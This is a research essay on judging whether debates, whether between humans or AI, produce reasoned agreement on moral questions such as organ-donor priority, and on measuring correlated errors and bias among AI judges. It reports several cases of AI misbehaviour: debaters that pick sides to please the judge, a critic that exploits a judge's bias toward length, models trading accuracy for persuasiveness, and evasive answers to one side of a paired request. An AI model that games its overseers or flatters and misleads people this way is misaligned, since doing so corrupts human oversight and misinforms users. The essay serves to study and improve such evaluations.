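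Their main argument applies whether or not moral realism is true. If realism is true, they think the correct view would probably strike most people as strange, even alien, so people might avoid learning it, or learn it and do nothing about it. If realism is false, there is no independent truth to draw people together, and ethics has too many "free parameters" for them to reach the same view on their own. Even two people who became classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, would have to agree on which of countless possible experiences is best. They would also have to agree on how to reflect, such as how much weight to give intuitions versus simplicity. The simulated person who could end up with either need or reciprocity is an example of this problem.

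An optimist can question both halves of this argument. Forethought gives little evidence that the moral truth would be alien, and people do sometimes act on unwelcome moral conclusions, as many vegetarians have done. The second half is persuasive about fine details but much less so about broad questions. People who would never agree on the best possible experience might still agree that torture is wrong, or on how to allocate kidneys. So the argument is a poor reason to expect a debate about organ donors to fail.

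Moorhouse and MacAskill also compare moral reflection to walking. Two people who set off from the same spot in slightly different directions are close after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles, assuming nothing pulls them back together. In the simulations where 870 starting points led to 22 end states, the demand for a simple theory did make views converge, though not all on the same one. It is unknown how closely real reflection resembles the walk or the simulations. Jackson and Medvedev's surveys don't settle this, because they track changes in societies rather than the results of careful thought.

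Forethought is more hopeful about compromise. If some people care mainly about preserving nature on Earth and others want to spread happiness as widely as possible, the first group could look after the Earth while the second settled distant galaxies. Both would get most of what they wanted without agreeing about ethics. Compromise works less well when both sides want the same resources, and some groups might threaten to create things that others find terrible. Will MacAskill has raised his estimate of the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, from below 1% to 5–10% of what it could be, largely because of the possibility of partial agreement and trade.

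Using organ donor registration only to break ties between equally sick patients could be a small trade of this kind. Supporters get some recognition for people who offered to give, and critics keep the rule that the sicker patient comes first. Both sides might vote for it after a debate without changing their minds about what donors deserve.

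## Telling reasoned agreement from persuasion and shared error

If a debate brings two sides together on organ donors, good arguments may have done it. But perhaps the winning side just had the better speaker, or some people went along with the majority, or everyone relied on the same misleading article. AI judges may agree because they learned from the same text. A tester can check for each of these:

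| Possible cause of the agreement | Test |
|---|---|
| A skilled speaker | Make the speakers swap sides |
| Conformity | Collect private answers before, straight after and months later |
| A common source | Give people different evidence, or ask them to suppose the source was wrong |
| Shared training data | Count how often the AI models make the same mistakes on questions with known answers |

### Swapping sides

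Suppose Ruth argues that registered organ donors should get priority, Sam argues that they shouldn't, and 70% of judges choose priority. The two then swap sides in front of new judges, and 40% choose priority. On average, priority wins 55% of the votes, but Ruth wins 65% (70% the first time and 60% the second). The votes depend more on who is speaking than on which position they defend. If the speakers were equally skilled, priority would get about the same share both times.

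*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* reports a test of this kind on questions without an answer key. The researchers asked four AI models from 2024 and 2025 for their views on 300 questions, mostly moral dilemmas, and kept the 145 on which every model gave a consistent answer when they reworded the question. The models then debated each other, and each argued for both answers to every question. A weaker model judged the debates.

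The judge gave 24 verdicts on each question and, on average, picked the same answer in 84.5% of them. So its verdicts depended mostly on which answer was being defended, but also on the debater, since OpenAI's o3 won more than 70% of the time.

This doesn't show that the judge was responding to good arguments. Nobody asked for its opinion before the debates, and a judge that ignored them would have picked the same answer 100% of the time. The researchers suspect that its prior beliefs played a substantial part. A tester should therefore ask judges for their answers before the debates, then check whether those who changed their minds moved towards a position or towards a speaker.

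It is also hard to make the speakers equally skilled, even when they may seem evenly matched because they are copies of one model. The models in this experiment won more often when they argued for what they had said they believed. Yet when another AI model compared their arguments, it rated the ones against their own beliefs as clearer and more relevant. The researchers point out that lying takes people more effort and often leads to more elaborate stories. A simpler explanation for the wins is that the judge shared many of the debaters' moral opinions, so a debater defending its own belief was often defending the judge's too. If so, the result is weak evidence that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Using debaters with opposite beliefs would help to separate the two explanations.

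Debaters may also choose a side to please the judge. When the researchers told a model about a judge whose character conflicted with the model's beliefs and let it pick a side, the model often switched to the side the judge would like. The tester should assign the sides and tell the debaters nothing about the judge.

### Persuasive and inaccurate

Speakers can also persuade people by giving them more information. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults talked with AI models that tried to change their minds about political issues. The most effective instruction, to provide plenty of facts and evidence, moved opinion by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 points when the model was only told to be as persuasive as possible.

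The researchers also checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was told to provide facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They estimate that the most persuasive combination of everything they tried would move people by 15.9 points, with 30% of claims inaccurate, compared with 16% in an average conversation.

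The false claims may not be what persuades people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. The instruction to provide facts raised the number of checkable claims GPT-4o made per conversation from fewer than ten to more than 25, and the extra errors may be a side effect of producing so many claims.

A later experiment supports the idea that volume matters. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI models with 56 elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. The debaters moved people's opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI models moved them 4.6 points further. The AI replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. Coaching the debaters did not close the gap on its own, but the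 two were equally persuasive when the researchers also limited the AI to a human's length and speed.

So a tester who wants to compare two positions should limit both sides to the same number of words, and preferably the same number of factual claims. She shouldn't rely on listeners to notice false claims, because in the 2026 experiment, the share of a speaker's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with listeners' feeling that the speaker had lied or made things up.

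The same weakness appears when an AI argues either side of a question whose answer is known. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), 3,996 Americans talked with an AI model that argued for or against a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers concluded that people do not naturally resist a misleading AI any more than an honest one. But telling the model to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting the theories.

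A tester can apply this idea by rerunning the debate with a fact-checker who removes false claims from both sides. If people no longer agree about organ donors, their agreement depended on those claims. The fact-checker won't catch a speaker who misleads with true facts. For example, a speaker might say that family consent in Israel rose by ten percentage points but leave out that the growth in registration explains only about two of them.

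### Private answers, now and later

To detect conformity, the tester needs answers that nobody else in the group will see. Suppose these are the shares of people who favour priority as a tie-breaker:

| When they answer | Share in favour |
|---|---|
| Privately, before the discussion | 50% |
| In a public vote at the end | 85% |
| Privately, straight afterwards | 65% |
| Privately, six months later | 58% |

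The public vote suggests a gain of 35 points, but the gain drops to 15 points when people answer alone and to 8 after six months. The tester should also survey people who didn't take part in the discussion to see how much opinions would have changed anyway.

The length of the delay can make a large difference. In the 2025 experiments on political issues, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with people from their 2026 experiments after five to ten months. The AI models' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

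If a change of mind fades, that doesn't prove it was a mistake, because people forget good arguments as well as bad ones. The tester could remind them of both sides' main points and ask again. If they return to the new view, they had probably forgotten the reasons for it, though the reminder may just have persuaded them again.

Another sign of conformity is that AI judges in the minority on a panel change their answers more often than those in the majority. Carro and colleagues told some judges to start from a true belief about the subject of a debate and others from a false one, then put them on panels after the debate. On panels of three copies of the same model, judges in the minority changed their answer during discussion 25% of the time, and judges in the majority 8% of the time. When the panel had to reach a consensus, the figures were 54% and 5%.

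This would do little harm if the minority were usually wrong. But when agreement was optional, correct minorities on uniform panels gave way *more* often than mistaken ones:

| Panel | Correct minority judges who gave way | Mistaken minority judges who gave way |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three judges, mixed models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
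| Seven judges, mixed models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

Mixed panels reversed the pattern, though the difference from uniform panels is statistically clear only for panels of seven. The judges on mixed panels also played people of different backgrounds, so it is unclear which kind of variety helped. Judges with false beliefs may have held on to them more firmly because the researchers had told them what to believe, and human judges might behave differently.

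Nobody can say which minority is right about giving organ donors priority, but a tester can still check whether other people's votes influence her judges. She could show all of them the same arguments, then tell half that one real group voted seven to two for priority and the other half that another real group voted seven to two against it. If the two halves reach different verdicts, the vote count influenced them.

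### When a majority is evidence

Following a majority can be sensible. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, proved his jury theorem, which applies to a choice between two answers, one of which is correct. If all judges have the same chance of being right, that chance is above one half, and their errors are independent, then increasing the number of judges (keeping it odd) makes the majority more likely to be right. Its chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows.

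For example, if each judge has a 60% chance of being right, the majority of three judges is right with probability 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 64.8%. This rises to 75% with 11 judges and about 98% with 101. But if each judge has only a 40% chance of being right, the majority of 101 judges has about a 2% chance.

In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann say the jury theorem's main metaphysical assumption is that one alternative is objectively correct. Someone who thinks moral claims only express attitudes can therefore apply the theorem to whether a priority rule would bring in more donors, but not to whether the rule is fair. Moral realists can apply it to both, but on fairness they need a reason to think the judges are right more than half the time, and they can't get one by scoring the judges' answers.

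Judges are independent if, whichever answer is correct, one judge's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Judges who share a source aren't independent in this sense, even if they never meet. Suppose the available evidence points to the right answer on 80% of questions, and each judge has a 70% chance of getting those right. The evidence is misleading on the other 20%, where each judge has only a 30% chance. A single judge is then right 62% of the time. A huge panel deciding by majority vote does better, but only up to 80%, because it gets nearly all the misleading questions wrong.

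Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) similarly prove a theorem in which large crowds are fallible but better than small groups. In their review *Jury Theorems* (2016), they argue that independence and competence are fundamentally in tension. In a debate, for example, hearing the same evidence and arguments may make judges more competent, but it also exposes them all to the same mistakes.

### The effective number of judges

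A simple formula estimates how many independent judges a panel is worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. To find r, a tester gives the judges many questions with known answers, scores each wrong answer 1 and each right answer 0, and averages the correlations between every pair of judges.

Averaging n judges with independent errors divides the variance of the error by n, because independent errors tend to cancel out. Shared errors don't cancel, so averaging judges whose errors are correlated divides the variance only by the effective number of independent judges. If the errors of any two of ten judges correlate at 0.5, that effective number is 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) = 10 / 5.5, or about 1.8.

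| Correlation r | 10 judges | 100 judges | Most that any panel can be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | No limit |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

Even a small correlation between judges' errors matters in a large group. If 100 people watch the same debate, a misleading remark can affect all of them, and with r at 0.1 they count as about nine independent judges. If the tester instead splits them evenly across ten debates, and errors in different debates are unrelated, they count as about 53.

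She can look for a common source by asking people what convinced them. If most of the supporters mention one report on donor numbers, she can ask them to suppose that it was wrong and answer again. She could also prepare different sets of evidence and hand them out at random. If only the readers of one set agree, their agreement is little better as evidence than a single opinion.

### AI models make the same mistakes

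Developers often use panels of AI models as judges, hoping that models from different companies will make different mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven companies on 1,000 items that asked how two sentences relate, such as whether one follows from the other. Each item also had answers from 100 people, and the most common answer counted as correct.

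The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. The panel got 72.0% right, barely more than the best single model's 71.8%. Kohli calculates that independent judges with the same individual abilities would have got about 94% right. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected if their errors were independent.

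Some of these "errors" may be defensible answers, because people disagree on many of the test's items. But Kohli found the same thing on a set of paired replies with a clearer answer key, where the nine models counted as 2.0 judges. Panels of ten people did better on the sentence tests, counting as 4.0 to 5.8 judges, though this estimate treats the people as interchangeable.

Larger comparisons suggest that improving the models doesn't solve the problem. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how much two models' mistakes overlap beyond what chance would produce given their accuracy, using a correction similar to Cohen's kappa. Across 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025)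 also found that more accurate models had more correlated errors. In one of their datasets, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance.

Those models are from 2025 or earlier, but newer work has similar results. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, and the best single model on 90.5%. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, so the vote rejected an available correct answer on about 14% of them.

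A model's confidence also doesn't reveal shared mistakes. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that when GPT-4.1 and a Claude model chose the same wrong answer, both tended to be highly confident in it. There were only 12 such cases, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

Goel and colleagues found that AI judges also give higher marks to models whose mistakes are similar to their own, even after allowing for accuracy. For example, a judge from the Qwen family marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on a multiple-choice version of the test. Choosing a judge from another company doesn't remove this bias if the judge and the model it marks make similar mistakes.

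All this makes agreement between AI systems much weaker evidence than agreement between the same number of independent judges. Suppose nine judges, each right 68% of the time, all answer yes to a question where yes and no were equally likely at the start. If their errors are independent, the odds that they are right are nearly 900 to 1. If their errors are so correlated that the nine provide only as much evidence as two independent judges, the odds are about 4.5 to 1.

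For the question about organ donors, the tester can't calculate even the second figure. Without an answer key, she can't tell a shared mistake from a shared insight, so she has to estimate r from other questions, such as factual ones about transplants. The correlation could easily be higher on moral questions if developers train their models towards similar values. She can at least include questions on which a popular belief is wrong, like the puzzle about the rolling circle. If the models all repeat the popular answer, she has reason to suspect that their agreement about organ donors also reflects what people often write.

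### Debaters who learn the judge's weaknesses

Shared errors become more dangerous when debaters train against a judge. Training rewards whatever wins, so debaters may learn to exploit the judge's systematic errors as well as to make arguments that ought to persuade it. The critic in Kenton and colleagues' experiment learned to write at great length because its judge was biased towards longer text.

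A tester can check whether a debater has learned to persuade one particular judge by testing it with judges that weren't used in training. If it wins 80% of its debates with its training judge and 55% with new judges, it has probably learned something about the training judge rather than the subject. The comparison works only if the new judges have different weaknesses from the training judge.

Mixed juries are a proposed remedy, since one member's error may not affect the others. The evidence for them is limited. Carro and colleagues found that discussion raised the accuracy of mixed seven-judge panels from 58% to 64% but did not help uniform ones. However, adding AI judges to a discussion did not improve people's accuracy significantly more than talking with other people did.

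Picking models from different companies is also not enough. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each of the seven companies, the panel's effective number fell from 2.2 to 1.9, because the best judges failed on the same hard items. A tester should therefore choose judges by comparing their mistakes.

### Arguments that pass every test

Suppose a speaker argues that registered donors should get priority for transplants, and tells the true story of a woman who registered at 18 and died waiting for a kidney. Any speaker can tell the story, so it may help the case for priority just as much after the speakers swap sides. Listeners may still remember it a year later and give the same answer in private. A fact-checker would find nothing to remove, and the story may move people of every background.

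The story could still be a poor reason to favour giving registered donors priority. Someone could tell an equally sad story about a patient who had never heard of the register and died after a registered donor went ahead of him. The tester can add that story and see whether opinions move back, but if they do, she has learned only that stories move people in both directions.

Calling the first story manipulative would also be premature. Firth's ideal observer vividly imagines everybody's experience, and a listener who had thought of the waiting list only as numbers may have been missing something important. The story misleads people if it makes them give her death more weight than it deserves, but the two sides disagree partly about how much weight it deserves.

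Researchers could also tell people afterwards that the speaker chose this story because it had worked best on earlier audiences, then ask whether they stand by their answer. If people withdraw it, they have rejected the influence by their own standards. But they may keep it because they recognised a good reason, or only to defend a change they have already made, and their answer won't show which.

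## Reaching a verdict on the method, and reporting divided answers

A tester who runs several of these checks will usually get mixed results. The method may do well on questions with known answers and pass the consistency tests, yet fail when the speakers swap sides. She can't decide from any single result whether to trust the method on the organ-donor question, so she needs a way to combine the results.

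### How psychologists manage without an answer key

Psychologists have the same problem, because nobody can look up how shy a person really is. In "Construct Validity in Psychological Tests" (1955), Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl called a quality like shyness a construct and explained how to test a measure of it, a process called construct validation. The researcher starts with a theory about how the construct relates to things she can observe, such as that shy people should talk less at parties and avoid giving speeches. She then checks whether scores on her questionnaire fit these predictions. Each success supports both the questionnaire and the theory.

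Failures are harder to interpret. Cronbach and Meehl list three possible explanations: the questionnaire doesn't measure shyness, the theory about shyness is wrong, or the experiment was a poor test of the prediction.

Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske added an important requirement in "Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix" (1959). A good measure should agree with different measures of the same thing, and it should agree much less with measures of other things. Here are some invented correlations for two shyness questionnaires:

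| | Questionnaire A | Questionnaire B |
|---|---|---|
| With friends' ratings of the person's shyness | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| With a questionnaire about sadness | 0.25 | 0.65 |

Questionnaire A looks good. Questionnaire B is somewhat related to shyness, but it agrees better with a questionnaire on a different subject. B may mostly measure sadness, or how people tend to fill in questionnaires. A researcher who looked only at the first row would have missed this.

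Measures of the same thing should also be as different as possible. If the same AI model judges two debates about organ donors and gives the same verdict both times, that shows little more than that the model is stable. It would be more convincing if people who read the evidence at home for a week also reached that verdict.

To use this approach on a debate method, the tester has to say what the construct is. A moral realist with some theory of how moral truth affects people's judgments could choose "the right answer about priority", but that doesn't suit someone who thinks there is no such answer. Nearly everyone can accept a more modest construct: how far judges' verdicts depend on the reasons they heard. The verdicts should then change when the reasons change, and should barely depend on who presented the reasons or who spoke first.

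### Combining four results

Suppose a tester runs debates about whether registered organ donors should get priority. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Factual questions about donation | Accuracy rises from 56% to 79% |
| Consistency across 20 pairs of patients | Judges with no contradictions rise from 61% to 88% |
| Spread of ratings from 0 to 10 | Standard deviation falls from 3.1 to 1.9 |
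| Swapping sides | Priority gets 72% of votes when the stronger speaker defends it and 38% when she attacks it |

With 200 judges in each version of the debate, the 34-point gap in the last row has a margin of error of about nine points, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

The method passed three tests out of four, which sounds good. But counting passes treats every test as equally informative. It is better to ask how likely each result would be under rival explanations. Let one explanation be that judges mainly follow the reasons, and the other that they mainly follow the better speaker. Before seeing any results, the tester writes down her estimates:

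| Result | Likelihood if judges follow reasons | Likelihood if judges follow the speaker | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good on the factual part | 80% | 60% | 1.33 |
| Consistent | 80% | 60% | 1.33 |
| Narrower spread | 60% | 60% | 1 |
| Verdict changes when speakers swap | 10% | 80% | 0.125 |

If she thought the two explanations equally likely at the start, she can multiply the ratios to get the odds. The first three give odds of 1.78, or a 64% chance that judges mainly follow reasons. The fourth reduces the odds to 0.22, or an 18% chance.

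The narrower spread has a ratio of 1 because a good argument and a charming speaker can both bring people's ratings closer together. In this example, ratings gathered around 6.1 when the stronger speaker defended priority and around 4.4 when she attacked it. The convergence is a reason for concern here because each audience converged on a different answer. The consistency result is only slightly better evidence, since judges can consistently apply whichever principle the stronger speaker gave them to all 20 pairs of patients.

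Reversing one result at a time shows which ones the verdict depends on:

| Change to the results | Chance that judges mainly follow reasons |
|---|---|
| None | 18% |
| Judges do badly on the factual part | 8% |
| Judges contradict themselves | 8% |
| The spread doesn't narrow | 18% |
| The verdict survives the swap | 89% |

Only the last change would rescue the method. Even then, 89% would be the chance that judges follow the reasons they hear, not the chance that priority is fair, because the debaters may have left out the best reasons or the judges may have started from bad values.

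The estimates are guesses, so the tester should try others. A critic might say that judges who follow the speaker would fail the swap only 50% of the time. The final figure then rises from 18% to 26%, which is still low. The multiplication also assumes that the test results are unrelated once we know which explanation is right. If three consistency tests all catch the same careless judges, they should count as roughly one test.

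This tester could fairly report something like:

*After these debates, judges knew more about how priority rules affect donation. Their views on whether registered donors deserve priority depended heavily on who argued for it. We recommend the format for the factual question and advise against using it to choose a rule.*

She shouldn't report that debate can't work on moral questions, because Cronbach and Meehl's three explanations apply to her failed test. The format may be faulty. She may have had one unusually uneven pair of speakers, which she can check by recruiting ten more pairs. Or her prediction may have been wrong, because a stronger speaker can win by thinking of better arguments, which ought to sway judges who follow reasons.

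A further experiment could test whether the stronger speaker wins by finding better points or by charm. The experimenter could give the weaker speaker all of the stronger speaker's points and run the debate again. If the gap between them mostly disappears, the stronger speaker had won by finding better points, and the remedy is to let both sides prepare with the same team. If the gap stays, the stronger speaker's delivery was probably winning the votes, and written debates might work better.

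### Most moral benchmarks use one answer per question

Suppose the tester switches to written debates, the method passes the swap, and 60% of judges favour priority while 40% oppose it. More debates don't change the split. If she records the result as "yes", she leaves out that the judges were divided.

Researchers who test AI models on moral questions usually do something similar. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveyed 69 papers that evaluated the moral competence of language models between 2020 and 2025. Of these, 52 (75%) compared the model's judgments with a reference answer, which might come from experts or the public. Only 28 checked whether the judgments were consistent, and 10 checked whether they were reasonable, meaning within acceptable limits even if they didn't match a particular answer.

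Snoswell and colleagues object that reasonable people often disagree about moral questions, so there may be no single correct answer to compare with. The objection is strongest where the reference answer is a majority vote on a disputed case. It is weaker for cases such as torturing someone for fun, where almost everybody agrees. Even a philosopher who doubts that moral truths exist may want an AI model to give the usual answer there.

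They would rather see tests of reasonableness and of the quality of a model's reasoning. On organ donors, both "yes" and "no" would presumably count as reasonable, while selling each kidney to the highest bidder probably wouldn't. Testing for reasonableness narrows the dispute, but people can still disagree about which answers are reasonable, since a few philosophers defend markets in organs.

The survey also found that researchers nearly always give the model a case with the morally relevant facts already picked out. It found only one paper that made the model find those facts in unsorted information, and only three that tested whether a model could tell that it needed to know more. This is a serious gap for the organ-donor question, because a model may respond sensibly when the tester writes that a patient had never heard of the register, but fail to notice the same fact on page nine of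 a medical file.

### Scoring against a distribution

Instead of choosing one correct label, a tester can score a method against the whole distribution of people's answers. A common score is cross-entropy:

cross-entropy = − the sum over all answers of [share of people who gave it × ln(probability the method gave it)]

Lower scores are better. If 60% of people say yes and the method gives "yes" a probability of 0.6, its score is −(0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.4 × ln 0.4) = 0.67. If it gives "yes" a probability of 0.95, the score is −(0.6 × ln 0.95 + 0.4 × ln 0.05) = 1.23. The second score is higher because the method gave "no" a probability of only 0.05, while 40% of people gave that answer.

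| Probability the method gives "yes" | Score if "yes" is the only correct label | Score against the 60/40 split |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.23 |
| 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The most confident method scores best under the first scoring rule and worst under the second. The best possible score against a 60/40 split is 0.67, the entropy of the split, which measures how divided the answers are. With two answers, entropy is highest, at 0.69, when people divide evenly.

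The tester needs to survey many people to estimate the distribution of answers. If 15 out of 25 say yes, the share is 60%, with a margin of error of about 19 points. She also needs to tell readers that the method's 0.6 is an excellent forecast of how people would answer, but not necessarily the probability that priority is right.

Some of the division may also come from mistakes. Suppose a quarter of the people who said no wrongly believed that registered donors jump ahead of dying patients. A debate that corrected them would move the split to 70/30. A method that gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 scores 0.70 against the original answers, slightly worse than a method that reproduces the mistaken answers. The tester should therefore collect answers from people who have the relevant facts, or at least correct obvious misunderstandings first.

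### Choosing whose answers count

Somebody also has to decide whose answers go into the distribution. In *Jury Learning* (2022), Mitchell Gordon and colleagues proposed letting the user of an AI system make that choice openly. They worked mainly on online comments, where people disagree about what is toxic. Their model learns to predict how each rater would label a comment. The user then describes a jury, for example by asking for more members of a group that the comments often attack. The system picks raters who fit the description, predicts their labels and combines them into a verdict. When practitioners chose their own juries, the verdict changed for 14% of comments.

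Suppose that support for priority is 75% among registered donors, 30% among patients who never registered and 50% among transplant doctors. These figures are also invented. The make-up of a jury of twelve then decides which side has the majority:

| Jury | Predicted support for priority |
|---|---|
| Four from each group | 52% |
| Eight registered donors, two unregistered patients, two doctors | 63% |
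| Two registered donors, eight unregistered patients, two doctors | 41% |

An ordinary survey also involves choosing a jury, but people may not notice the choice because the jury is whoever happened to answer. Jury learning makes the choice explicit, so people can argue about it. It also lets a user pick the jury that gives the verdict she wants. A tester can prevent this by fixing the jury before she sees any results and reporting the verdicts of a few other plausible juries.

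The jurors are only predictions, though. Real jurors who heard the debate could change their minds in ways the model didn't learn from their old answers, so for a rule about kidneys, it seems worth asking actual people.

### Matching opinion is not being right

The main objection to both techniques is that they reward a method for matching what people think, and people can be wrong. In 1958, 4% of Americans told Gallup they approved of marriage between Black and white people. By 2021, 94% did. A system that gave approval a probability of 0.04 in 1958 would have earned the best possible cross-entropy score.

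The objection doesn't depend on moral realism. Realists will say that the system matched a moral error, but an expressivist can also condemn the majority view of 1958, since she is expressing her own attitude and doesn't have to defer to a survey. A relativist who ties moral truth to a society's standards has the weakest grounds for objecting, but even she could say that many respondents misunderstood what their own standards implied.

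Jury learning has the same problem. A user in 1958 could have chosen a jury of couples whose marriages were illegal, and would have got a better answer. But she would have needed some reason to trust that jury over the majority, and the method doesn't give her one.

The simplest fix is to report only what was found. The statement "About 60% of informed people in this sample favour priority" may be true on any view of morality. If a hospital wants a rule that the public will accept, this finding may be most of what it needs. To conclude that "priority is right", the hospital needs an argument about organ donors, which a better score won't provide.

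### Even-handedness as a separate standard

If people remain divided, a tester can also ask whether the method treats both sides fairly. For example, the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI both published tests of political bias in late 2025, though they defined bias differently.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test in which researchers use paired prompts to ask a model for help on the same topic from opposite political positions. For instance, they request one essay defending Democratic health policy and another defending Republican health policy. An AI grader then checks whether the two responses are equally helpful, detailed and well supported. It also records whether the model mentions opposing views and whether it refuses the request. The test used 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics.

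The even-handedness scores were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. Anthropic treats the first four as about equal. The comparison wasn't entirely fair, because Claude, Grok and Llama ran with their usual background instructions, which Anthropic says can noticeably affect the scores, while GPT-5 and Gemini had none.

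Results differed on the other measures. Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views most often, but in only 46% of responses. A model that writes two equally strong, equally one-sided essays scores well on the main measure of even-handedness but poorly on acknowledging opposing views. Which measure matters more depends on the use. A debater should be able to argue one side well, while an adviser to an undecided hospital committee should bring up the other side without being asked.

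Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the main grader, so it graded its own responses as well as those of other models. As a check, the researchers had other models grade some of the same responses. GPT-5 agreed with Sonnet on even-handedness 92% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.1 agreed 94% of the time, compared with 85% agreement in a similar exercise with people. This suggests that AI graders apply the instructions more uniformly, but they are not necessarily more accurate, because AI models often share mistakes.

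Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* also reports where the graders disagreed, which was most of all over Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one response sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. For example, a model might write a rousing essay for giving organ donors priority, then answer a request for the opposite essay by saying that the subject is complex. Someone who looks only for slanted language may find nothing wrong with the second answer, but a critic of priority who wanted an essay would disagree.

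OpenAI looked for bias in individual answers instead of comparing pairs. For OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), researchers wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions of each question running from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 graded the answers from 0 to 1, where 0 is unbiased, by looking for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
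- amplifying the user's political slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more fully when the user hadn't asked for that
- refusing to answer without a good reason

The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than OpenAI's earlier ones, which had worst-case scores of 0.138 (o3) and 0.107 (GPT-4o). All the models did well on neutral questions and worse on charged ones, especially charged liberal ones. Even the example answers that OpenAI had written to illustrate objectivity didn't score zero, so a small positive score may reflect a strict grader more than a biased model.

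OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses to real users show signs of political bias. That figure is low partly because most conversations aren't political. If one response in 500 were about politics, 0.01% of all responses would be 5% of the political ones.

A model could pass Anthropic's test for political bias and fail OpenAI's. If it enthusiastically agrees with every user, liberal or conservative, its paired responses might be equally long, helpful and well supported, so it could score well on Anthropic's main measure. But OpenAI's grader should mark it down for amplifying each user's slant. Anthropic says there is no agreed definition of political bias, and both tests focused on the United States.

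The companies have kept doing this. Anthropic's June 2026 report on a new model still has a section on political bias and even-handedness, next to one on election integrity.

### A neutral adviser can be a partisan judge

A model that gives users balanced answers may still take sides in another role. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) tested five models from 2024, including GPT-4o, on about 900 questions with two defensible answers. One question was whether a patient should undergo a procedure that would leave him paralysed but save four others from paralysis. Where the researchers had data on people's answers, they generally kept only questions on which at most 70% gave the same answer.

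Each model answered the questions directly, judged short statements for each side, and took part in debates that another model judged. The models could always give a neutral answer or declare a tie. They were fairly neutral when they answered directly, but picked a side much more often as judges or in debates. Debate judges also tended to stick to their first view, whichever models were debating.

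This is a good reason to test a model in the role it will have. But a judge can pick a winner without being biased. The judges said the quality of the reasoning and presentation influenced them, and one statement may have been better written. Radharapu and colleagues reduced some obvious distortions by limiting the length of the statements and alternating their order. A tester could go further by having each writer defend both answers, as in the side-swapping test.

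Even-handedness is also a different goal from truth. Tossing a coin to decide about organ donors would be perfectly even-handed, but it wouldn't help find the right answer. Equal treatment can also mislead on the factual part of the question. If good data showed that a priority rule had raised registrations, a summary that gave equal space to people who denied it would be less accurate. Under Anthropic's guidelines, Claude should present several perspectives where there is no "empirical or moral consensus", so someone must first decide whether there is one.

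Another of those guidelines would work well for reporting a divided result. Under it, Claude should describe each side's views in terms that side would recognise and support, a standard known as the ideological Turing test. A tester can show her summary of the organ-donor dispute to supporters and critics and ask each group to rate the description of its own position. If supporters rate theirs 9 out of 10 and critics rate theirs 4, she should rewrite the summary before publishing it.

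### Declining to give a verdict

A method can also return no answer when people are divided. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell accept that a driver whose brakes fail has to swerve left or right at once, even if she doesn't know which is better, but they believe that for long-term safety "a safe fallback usually exists: inaction." An AI system that recognises a disagreement can choose an action that is reasonable whoever is right, or send the question back to people for more discussion. Irving and Askell say that delay may not be the best choice but is hopefully safe, because it leaves the world as it would be without a powerful AI system.

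The first option can settle many cases. Imagine a system that recommends which of two patients should receive a kidney. If the sicker patient is also the registered donor, supporters and critics of donor priority will both choose her. If they agree like this on 70 out of 100 pairs, the system can recommend a patient in those and pass the other 30 to a committee.

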